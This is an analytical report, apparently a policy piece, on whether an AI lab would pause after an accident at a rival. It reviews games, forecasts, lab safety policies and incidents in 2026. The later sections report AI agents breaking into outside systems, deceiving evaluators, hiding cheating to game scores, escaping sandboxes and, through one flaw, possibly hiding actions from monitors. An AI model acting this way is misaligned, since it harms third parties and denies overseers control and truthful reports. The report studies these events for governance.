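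AI incidents are likely to leave a wide range of possible thresholds. A break-in by an AI agent can show that current models are dangerous without showing how capable a model must be to cause a catastrophe, or how much safety work would prevent one. Executives could therefore agree that the danger was real and still pause too briefly. Such a warning would probably still be better than none, because the same summary of the experiments reports that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face no threshold.

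A more severe accident can make up for some of the uncertainty. In the example, if it persuaded the labs that each would lose 25 in a disaster instead of 10, an extra month would be worth 1.25 even with the wide range, and a six-month pause would be stable.

Labs could also agree on a threshold, such as the capability ceiling that Pachocki proposed. Each company would then know what the others expected of it. But the ceiling wouldn't have the same effect as the known threshold in the experiments, where falling just short risks a large loss. A lab that went slightly past the ceiling would probably suffer no accident, so the agreement would need some other penalty for breaking it.

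The experiments are most useful for comparisons like these. Because the researchers changed one condition at a time, they can be fairly confident that uncertainty about the threshold caused the collapse. The success rates are a poor guide to what five companies would do.

### Acting out an AI race

Role-play exercises are closer to the subject but much less controlled. The longest-running one with published findings is Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which two teams usually play governments and two play technology companies. A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). In each turn, every team divides its research effort among AI technologies and chooses up to two policy actions. Teams commit to their moves before they learn what the others have done, so a company can't respond to a rival's pause until the next turn.

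Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, drew lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. They report that races were destabilising, that international agreements often emerged but were hard to sustain, and that unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of a game. Axios reported that players running companies would stress safety to governments but not inside their own firms.

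These lessons come from what three senior facilitators recalled when an outside interviewing specialist questioned them. They describe recurring patterns but do not include how often players paused. The facilitators had helped to design the game, partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, so a typical game probably left players worried about racing. The games are better evidence of how an agreement might break down than of how often companies would make one.

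The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, has run similar exercises. It drew on about 25 of them for *AI 2027*, its scenario of how AI development could go. The scenario has one ending in which the leading lab slows down and another in which it keeps racing. No one seems to have published how often the players in those exercises slowed down, or why.

The roles that organisers assign can decide the result. In one AI Futures session, the American government was unusually competent and worried about AI, and it led an international pause that let the humans win easily. In another, China's government played that role, the other human players behaved as the organisers expected their real counterparts to, and the AIs won easily. Two sessions are weak evidence, but they suggest that the outcome depends heavily on which government takes the warning seriously.

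### What officials reached for in a crisis

RAND, an American research organisation, has run the largest series of war games. According to its researcher Rich Girven, by October 2025 it had held 52 sessions using nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player-hours. In most of the sessions with published results, the players advise the American president, so these sessions are better evidence about governments than about labs.

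*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of "Robot Insurgency", a game about an extreme warning shot. The runs began in spring 2025, and the 50 players were 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

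In the first turn, the players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to deter it from going further, perhaps against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They could not easily do both, which is a reason to expect governments to hesitate after an incident with an unclear cause.

In all four runs, the players wanted to shut down infected machines and to have a back channel to China. The capabilities and plans that Smith and colleagues list do not include a halt to AI development, but at least some players in every run wanted a plan to develop and deploy AI quickly to defend against further attacks.

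The exercise is limited evidence, because the players had two hours to deal with an emergency, and a ban on new training runs would not have stopped agents that were already loose. A government might contain the agents first and turn to a moratorium weeks later. But the exercise suggests that a severe AI accident could create political demand for more AI, at least in defence, as well as for a pause.

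Fear of China had a similar effect on players in another RAND scenario. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of "Two Moonshots", in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build human-level AI within 12 months and an American company then claims to have built it. Players who worried more about falling behind China wanted to hold back its progress or speed up America's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with China. The scenario contains no accident, so it cannot show whether one would have changed the players' minds.

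*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer had government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed point at which the attacks became a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks, and acting against the company would have meant admitting that their government had backed a dangerous product.

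Then a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The ministers lost their leverage over FlowGPT's developer. If a government had ordered the developer to stop in the first turn, it would still have faced the same attacks in the second.

All these exercises are more useful for finding obstacles to a pause than for estimating how likely one is. Players don't lose revenue, staff or a lead by pausing, and those playing chief executives have no shareholders to answer to. If players refused to pause even under those conditions, that would be a bad sign, but their readiness to pause would be much weaker evidence of what real labs would do.

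### What forecasters expected

Public forecasts made before the 2026 incidents put low odds on a pause. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) asked users of a forecasting website whether any of the three companies would announce before 2026 that it was pausing "all training runs above a certain size" for safety reasons. The question opened in March 2024, and its 85 participants gave a combined forecast of 2.5%.

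A coordinated step looked somewhat more likely. In Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023), which opened that May, 58 forecasters gave a 10% chance that at least three labs would jointly commit to constrain their AI's capabilities before 2026. Metaculus resolved the question "No".

On Manifold, where people bet with play money, a market on whether OpenAI would voluntarily pause "capabilities R&D" before 2027 stood at 16% in January 2025. Manifold lists it as a related question on the page for *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*.

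The differences between these figures may owe as much to wording as to opinion. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI paused training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Kalshi's *AIPAUSE* sets the rules for a real-money betting contract that would pay out if OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind or xAI paused training or development of "any model" for safety reasons, so a short halt to one model would be enough. The first Metaculus question required a halt to every run above some size, so the same pause could count under Kalshi's rules but not under Metaculus's.

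There seems to be no public forecast, with stated question wording and sample, of whether a government would order a halt after an AI accident. Opinion polls are no substitute because they measure whether people would support a pause, not whether they expect one.

Nor does there seem to be a forecast of the conditional question, how likely one lab is to stop after an incident at another. The unconditional figures do put a ceiling on it. If $S$ is a warning shot before the deadline and $H$ is a halt following it, then

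$$P(H \mid S) \le \frac{P(\text{any halt})}{P(S)}.$$

If a forecaster accepted the 2.5% figure and put the chance of a warning shot before 2026 at 20%, she could consistently give at most a 12.5% chance that a halt would follow one. If she put the chance of a warning shot at 5%, she could go as high as 50%. The low forecasts could therefore mean that people expected labs to ignore a warning, or that they did not expect a warning so soon.

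## What have the labs promised to do?

The leading Western labs have all published safety policies, and in most of them the lab promises to hold back a dangerous model or stop developing it. These promises are nearly always triggered by something the lab finds in its own models. Policies that mention rivals often allow the lab to take fewer precautions if those rivals are careless. No lab seems to have promised to pause if a competitor has an accident.

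### When a lab's own tests go badly

Anthropic made the best-known promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. If a model could do certain dangerous things, such as help someone make a biological weapon, the policy required Anthropic to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). The company wrote, in a passage PC Gamer later quoted, that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

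The policy did affect how Anthropic worked. In its announcement of version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026), the company says the policy led it to build better filters against weapons-related requests, which it switched on in May 2025 as part of the ASL-3 safeguards. It also took the details fairly seriously: the policy's update page (Anthropic, 2026) lists the first year's lapses, including a round of tests that finished three days late. But Anthropic said it had met the ASL-3 requirements at reasonable cost, and it seems never to have announced a pause under the pledge. Nobody therefore learned what it would have done if keeping the promise had meant falling behind rival labs.

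OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, with its "High" and "Critical" thresholds, has a similar structure. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI's own leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs, and the company's top management decides. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but by 18 August it was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The 2025 wording may therefore not be a good guide to what the company will do after the next incident.

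In its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind promised to act if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready. It would either put further deployment or development on hold, or add other precautions such as more precise tests, so it could keep the promise without pausing.

Meta was blunter in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, which said it would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" somebody to carry out a catastrophic attack if it could not reduce that risk. The word "uniquely" matters when several labs have similar capabilities, because once a rival has released a model that can do the same thing, Meta's model no longer enables the attack uniquely. Meta could then argue that it had no duty to stop.

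One condition for releasing a model under xAI's August 2025 framework is that it lies in fewer than half of the cases in a test of honesty under pressure. The company also said that it might temporarily shut down a system in use if leaving it running would make a catastrophe materially more likely. It made no comparable promise about training.

The most widely signed promise is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba. Each promised to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below that level. Each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them, so one could stop while the other 15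 carried on without breaking the commitments.

The labs could easily revise all these promises, partly by design. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared if-then commitments to a "minimum viable product", an early version that a company releases to find out what is wrong with it. He argued that waiting for rigorous methods could take decades, and noted that Google had called its own framework exploratory. Releasing early and revising is a reasonable way to develop safety practices, but it makes the promises less useful to rivals, because a lab deciding whether to stop needs to know that its competitor's policy will still apply in six months.

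After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI also introduced a much smaller pause that can start without an executive's decision. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's new monitoring tools should alert safety staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour by a model, and trigger an automatic pause if staff can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a similar system that blocks a model's apparent attempts to escape its test environment and ends the task. These tools can stop a dangerous task quickly, but they do not halt a research programme.

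### When rivals do not stop

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) with version 3.0, which dropped the pledge to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, gives the main justification for the change as a collective action problem, since the overall danger depends on what every frontier lab does. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

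One of the three reasons Anthropic gave in its announcement was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the tests did not show that they were dangerous either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its own uncertainty made the case for action hard to argue.

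Another reason was the political climate, which had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. The last reason was that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements on its own. According to a RAND report that Anthropic cited, protecting model weights from the most capable foreign intelligence services is "currently not possible" and would likely require help from national security agencies. Under the old policy, a requirement that nobody could meet would have meant an indefinite pause.

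This argument is coherent and resembles the case in the two-lab game where stopping alone removes little of the risk. But Anthropic made the change before it had faced the problem. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, describes a careful developer pausing while careless ones set the pace, and adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". The earlier policy already had a footnote, in place since October 2024, that allowed Anthropic to consider lowering its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection.

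Version 3.4 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone, but an appendix lists two situations in which it will delay development and deployment if necessary:

- *Anthropic is ahead.* If it has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
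- *Everyone else is careful.* If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

A leader's duty to wait is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which a leader takes precautions in proportion to its lead. But Amodei estimates that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could seldom be sure that nobody else was close.

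The promise to match careful rivals is a form of conditional cooperation, which is what an assurance game requires. The difficulty is that it depends on strong evidence about all competitors. If four competitors are close enough to count, and Anthropic is 80% sure that each one's safety case is sound, the chance that all four are sound is only about 41%, assuming the judgements are independent. That is hardly strong evidence. And if every lab adopted the same clause, each could carry on while it waited for proof about the others, so the clause helps only once the labs are already behaving well.

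Both promises also depend on what counts as "highly capable". Anthropic applies the term to models that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or that coincide with a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. An acceleration counts if the pace of progress has doubled and the automation of research is plausibly a large part of the reason. If a normal year brought a ninefold increase in effective computing power, counting both extra hardware and better algorithms, a doubled pace would bring an 81-fold increase. The July revision added that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it enough to keep the overall pace constant. So AI could be doing a large share of AI research without triggering either promise.

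Anthropic added in April 2026 that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, and it now writes that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Anthropic could therefore pause after a rival's accident, but the rival has no way to predict whether it would.

In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it might adjust its own safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and determine that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the provision drew criticism at the time.

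The third condition is weaker than it looks. If a reckless rival has already made a dangerous capability available to everybody, a second system with the same capability may add little to the total risk, so OpenAI could loosen its rules and still satisfy the condition. In the two-lab game, this is the case where $p - q$ is close to zero. But the clause applies only when a rival releases a dangerous system, so OpenAI could not use it to justify dropping its own safeguards just because a rival refused to join a pause in training.

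Google DeepMind added a similar reservation in February 2025. It described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that whether it adopted them might depend on whether other developers did. The danger is that one careless release can give several companies with such clauses a reason to relax their safeguards, one after another.

Unlike the other commitments, the OpenAI Charter of 2018 includes a promise to stop competing with a rival and start assisting it, if that rival is a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years.

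This would end the race between the two companies, since OpenAI would have no lead to defend. But OpenAI decides whether a rival shares the right values and how close it is to success, and the company seems never to have invoked the clause. The clause also wouldn't help after an accident, because OpenAI would be unlikely to assist a lab whose AI agents had just broken into somebody's computers.

### When governments act

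Several labs have said they would accept stricter limits if governments imposed them on everyone, which is more a policy position than a promise. Anthropic writes that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if outside bodies judged the safety arguments of all frontier developers. It also writes that countries should harmonise their standards to avoid a race to the bottom.

Some written promises are now legally enforceable. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines for violations. The framework must cover certain topics, including risk thresholds, safeguards and the security of model weights. But each company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and it can change its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a separate document to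 meet legal requirements, and OpenAI said in May 2026 that its Preparedness Framework covers internal practices that go beyond current law. A rival that hoped a court would enforce a pause clause would therefore first have to check that the clause was in the legal document.

### From policies to public statements in 2026

The incidents of summer 2026 led to commitments made in letters and essays instead of formal policies. In July, employees of frontier companies published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. One signatory, OpenAI researcher Leo Gao, compared rapid self-improvement by AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called for coordination to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society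 time to adapt.

Endorsing a letter commits a company to much less than writing a rule into its safety policy. Still, after the letter, an executive who wanted to slow down could expect some support inside rival companies as well as in his own. That expectation matters in an assurance game, where each player prefers to cooperate if it expects the others to.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, Amodei (2026) came closer than any of the written policies to saying how a lab should respond to somebody else's accident. He argued that every frontier company should act as if the attack on Hugging Face had happened to it, because similar but less severe incidents had occurred across the industry. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of equally misaligned agents could take over much of the internet.

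He also explained why he had changed his mind about slowing down. In 2023, he wrote, the models had been too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, so a pause would have bought time that nobody could use well. Current models showed enough deception and other bad behaviour to be worth studying, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its training, safety practices and incidents.
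2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including on how to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, not to a pause. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". But if evaluators could confirm to outsiders that a company had stopped a training run, a later pause would be easier to believe. This would reduce the problem of hidden progress, which ruins cooperation in Fudenberg and Koh's models.

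Altman replied the same day, agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier" and promising that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. Musk posted that Amodei was right. He later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Such a pause would apply only to releases.

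Hassabis also endorsed the essay, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. But ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and had pointed to Meta's decision to delay a Muse model over safety concerns.

Altman's reply shows that one lab can match another's promise within hours. It is weaker evidence that he would match a pause, because a company that admits evaluators spends some money and gives up some secrecy but loses very little of its position in the race. The steps that would have required greater sacrifices depended on other people. Amodei wanted companies to start setting standards together while legislation was pending, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. But competition law may stand in the way,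 a problem Felstead (2026) had raised in June in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

Karpf (2026) agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed the terms for slowing down. The objection applies to almost every promise here, since the company that would lose money by stopping usually decides whether the condition for stopping has been met. Outside evaluators would only partly help, because they can report that a lab has broken its own rules but the lab still writes those rules.

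OpenAI's November proposals were more ambitious. Pachocki suggested a common ceiling on capability in an essay on 22 November, and on 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expanded the idea in *Humans Must Retain Control Over the Future*. They want limits, rising in tiers, on how far AI can surpass humans. Before moving up a tier, a company would have to show that it had protected itself against the next tier's risks. The first test would be whether people could see and understand what a model was doing. OpenAI promised to publish its perplexity results regularly. It also said it would rather give up superintelligence than build it at the cost of human control.

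The plan would give labs a shared exit condition, which the existing frameworks lack. But Altman and Brockman want the whole industry to agree to it, because otherwise a cautious company would lose to a careless one. They did not promise to stop at a tier if others refused. UA.News points out that OpenAI did not explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

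On the same day, in the essay that announced the pretraining delay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic believed it could build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise depends the least on rivals of all the current ones, but it is also one of the hardest to check because it depends entirely on what Anthropic believes. Something more specific may follow, since the company promised in a 19 October roadmap to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

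The table lists the main promises and proposals made up to early December 2026.

| Promise or proposal | Trigger | Who judges | What a rival's refusal changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause pledge (2023, dropped February 2026) | Capabilities outrun the required safeguards | Anthropic | Little at first; from October 2024, Anthropic could consider weaker safeguards |
| Anthropic, version 3.4: delay when ahead | A "highly capable" model and a clear lead | Anthropic | The duty ends if a rival catches up |
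| Anthropic, version 3.4: match careful rivals | All close competitors can make strong safety arguments | Anthropic | One careless competitor removes the duty |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025 text, under revision) | "High" for deployment, "Critical" for development | OpenAI's management, with internal advice | OpenAI may loosen its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system |
| OpenAI's Charter (2018) | A safety-conscious rival is close to human-level AI | OpenAI | Nothing; OpenAI would be the one to stop competing |
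| Google DeepMind's framework (2024, revised 2025) | A model reaches a warning level before safeguards are ready | Google | Google may not adopt all its safeguards |
| Meta's framework (2025) | A model "uniquely" enables a catastrophic attack | Meta | A rival's equivalent release could mean that the trigger is not met |
| xAI's framework (2025) | A running system makes catastrophe materially more likely | xAI | Nothing stated |
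| Seoul commitments (2024) | Risks stay above a company's own threshold | Each company | Nothing stated |
| Embedded evaluators (September 2026) | None; Anthropic and OpenAI committed at once | Outside evaluators check compliance | Nothing for Anthropic, which committed unilaterally |
| OpenAI's capability tiers (November 2026, proposal) | Safeguards are not ready for the next tier | Not specified | The plan depends on industry-wide agreement |
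| Amodei's promise to stop (November 2026) | Anthropic no longer believes it can build AI safely | Anthropic | Nothing stated |

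## What did the labs do after the incidents of 2026?

Between July and early December 2026, the labs had several occasions to pause in response to events at other labs. OpenAI's AI agents attacked another company, three of its competitors disclosed break-ins of their own, and OpenAI twice announced that it had halted work on its most capable models. These events are the closest thing we have to a direct test of whether an accident at one lab stops the others, but the test was mild because nobody died and OpenAI's halts were short.

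### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that somebody had broken into its systems a few days earlier. OpenAI found on 20 July that the intruders were probably its own agents, which it had been running in a test of hacking skills. 吴 (2026) reported in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* that the agents communicated between environments that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, deceived their evaluators and tried to cover up their cheating. No human had told the agents to do any of this.

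METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, published its own account in August, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

That last finding gave rival labs the most reason to worry, because their models also learn to pursue high scores during reinforcement learning (RL).

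### OpenAI's halts

OpenAI quickly stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a limited, safer way to run code fairly soon, then decided case by case what else could resume. It also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it secured its research environments and extended its monitoring. The company announced these measures on 18 August. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra* (2026). Smaller training runs continued in the meantime, partly to check how the models behaved before the large run began.

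Monitoring may slow OpenAI down more than the pause did. The company estimates that its new system uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. With a fixed supply of chips, OpenAI could then do only $1/1.2$, or 83%, as much of that work. Over a year, it would lose about nine weeks of that work, compared with two weeks for the RL pause. This calculation covers only monitored work and assumes that chips are what limits it.

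The pause had a smaller effect on what customers could buy. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to AFP, six days after the largest run restarted.

The second halt followed a smaller incident. An agent was practising searches in an environment that should have had no internet access, and it found a way to contact an outside chatbot. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, it tested the chatbot with a simple question about France and then sent 18 requests for help with its task. OpenAI stopped that training run. On 25 September it announced that it was also pausing "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. (Inference means running a trained model.)

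ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for software developers kept working, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report on the Beijing news site 千龙网. OpenAI said it would never restart the affected run and would begin a new one with more measures to keep the model on task. The training had already penalised escapes of this kind, so the company could not fix the problem just by adding a penalty.

The incident was also an early test of the monitoring that OpenAI had described in August, with mixed results. The system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and reviewers were looking at it three minutes later. But staff took two and a half hours to end the task, well past OpenAI's 30-minute limit for resolving a serious alarm. They had to end it by hand because an automatic safety switch had failed.

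Press reports disagree about the date of the incident. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, which carries a Reuters story, puts it on 2 September. But OpenAI's post of 23 October, as quoted by the Indian newspaper The Tribune, puts the restart on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began. By that account the pause began on 20 September, the date OpenAI had also used in its report of 25 September, so Reuters probably left the zero off "20".

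OpenAI's wider halt may have lasted less than 11 days. The company wrote on 25 September that it had stopped the affected run and "subsequently" decided to pause the other work. If the other work stopped only on the day of the announcement, the wider halt lasted six days.

It is also unclear whether pretraining ever stopped. The words "with tool-use" could apply to training as well as to inference, and a model does not normally use tools during pretraining. When OpenAI announced the restart, it mentioned only RL and internal inference. Headlines about a halt to training therefore probably overstated how much had stopped.

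An Associated Press story, published by KQED as *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, linked the halt to earlier incidents involving government websites. Those incidents may have added to the pressure on OpenAI, but the company attributed the halt to the escape on 20 September.

On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Shelving the release meant giving up sales, whereas OpenAI's training halts had left its products on the market.

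OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to resume. During the September halt, it had teams of agents attack its research systems, and they found several ways to escape and reach the internet. The company fixed these weaknesses and restarted. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found further vulnerabilities in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the groups said on 22 October, three weeks after the restart, that they had not verified this.

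### Anthropic's halts

In July and August, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its own hacking tests. According to 千龙网, it found three cases in which its models had reached real computers outside the test. It disclosed a fourth in September. A testing partner had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. Two of the affected organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

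Anthropic gave more details in its October S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported that the four sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. In one, an early version of a model kept working on an impossible task, gained administrator access to an outside system and reached somebody's personal data. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight or coordinate with one another, which makes these cases less alarming than the attack on Hugging Face.

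Anthropic suspended some of the hacking tests it runs before releasing a model and paused its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. It put the length of the RL pause at several weeks in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work. Other training continued, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

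The pretraining delay came later and was a different kind of halt. Amodei attributed it to security and alignment in his essay of 30 November. Anthropic had already disclosed, on 26 October, what was almost certainly the same delay in the risk section of its S-1. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), the company said there that it needed to protect the weights from theft. Press accounts of the filing do not mention alignment as a reason. Either Anthropic added that aim during November or it thought investors would care more about theft.

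The six-week delay could mean more lost progress than its length suggests. METR spent 12 August to 29 October inside Anthropic and, according to the blog Tech Trenches, concluded that the models' capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At double the earlier rate, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a three-month delay would have before. But that assumes the whole company stopped work, and Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued.

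Anthropic also held back the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse more reliably. The hold did not cover Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, which came out on 9 November.

### Meta, Google, xAI and the Chinese developers

Zuckerberg spoke in September about Meta's delay of a Muse model but did not link the delay to OpenAI. The *Hindustan Times* reported that Meta had released another model, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August, with weights that anyone can download.

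Google seems to have announced no safety halt after disclosing that Gemini had broken into outside systems. It did delay its new flagship model by two months, but *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (The Business Times, August 2026) reported that this was because the model lagged behind rivals in areas such as coding. The article drew on Reuters interviews with people who knew about Gemini's development. In April, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had told hundreds of employees to move faster.

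On 5 August Hassabis handed the running of Google DeepMind to his deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu, and became chair, with fewer management duties. In January he had said he would favour a pause if every competitor joined, but his remark is now weaker evidence of what Google would do.

Google announced its next flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, the day before OpenAI ended its second halt. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a mocking account of Amodei's essay, counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Amodei considers this a danger and wants a law to slow it down.

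Google's releases don't prove that it was racing, although they look like it. Google started the period behind, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, a follower can go at full speed until it catches up and still be cooperating. A better test would be whether Google slows down once it is level with the leaders, and by early December it had shown no sign of doing so.

xAI and the leading Chinese developers seem to have announced neither an incident nor a pause. Musk's company released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, according to 9to5Mac, and DeepSeek released an experimental model, V4 Flash, on 21 August, according to Bloomberg. Their silence is weak evidence that nothing went wrong, since Google's break-ins in May stayed secret for four months.

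| Lab | What stopped | How long | Stated reason | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | RL on models intended for deployment; the largest planned RL run | Two weeks; until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack; Astra's hacking ability | Smaller training runs; existing products |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days at most | An agent reached the internet | ChatGPT and the developer service |
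| OpenAI, October | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date in the first reports | The model exceeded its authority in tests | Existing products |
| Anthropic, summer | Some hacking tests; higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks for the RL environments | Its own models' break-ins | Other training; Opus 5.5 |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Security of the weights; alignment | Smaller-scale research |
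| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Until it detects misuse better | Misuse | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| Meta, by September | Release of a Muse model | Not stated | Safety and security | Muse Glimmer, released in August |
| Google, by August | Release of its flagship Gemini | Two months | Weak performance | The Gemini 4 series, from the autumn |
| xAI and DeepSeek | Nothing announced | – | – | Grok 4.6; V4 Flash |

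### Did anyone stop because a rival had?

No lab seems to have said that it paused because a rival did. After the two announced halts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI did not publicly stop work in response to either.

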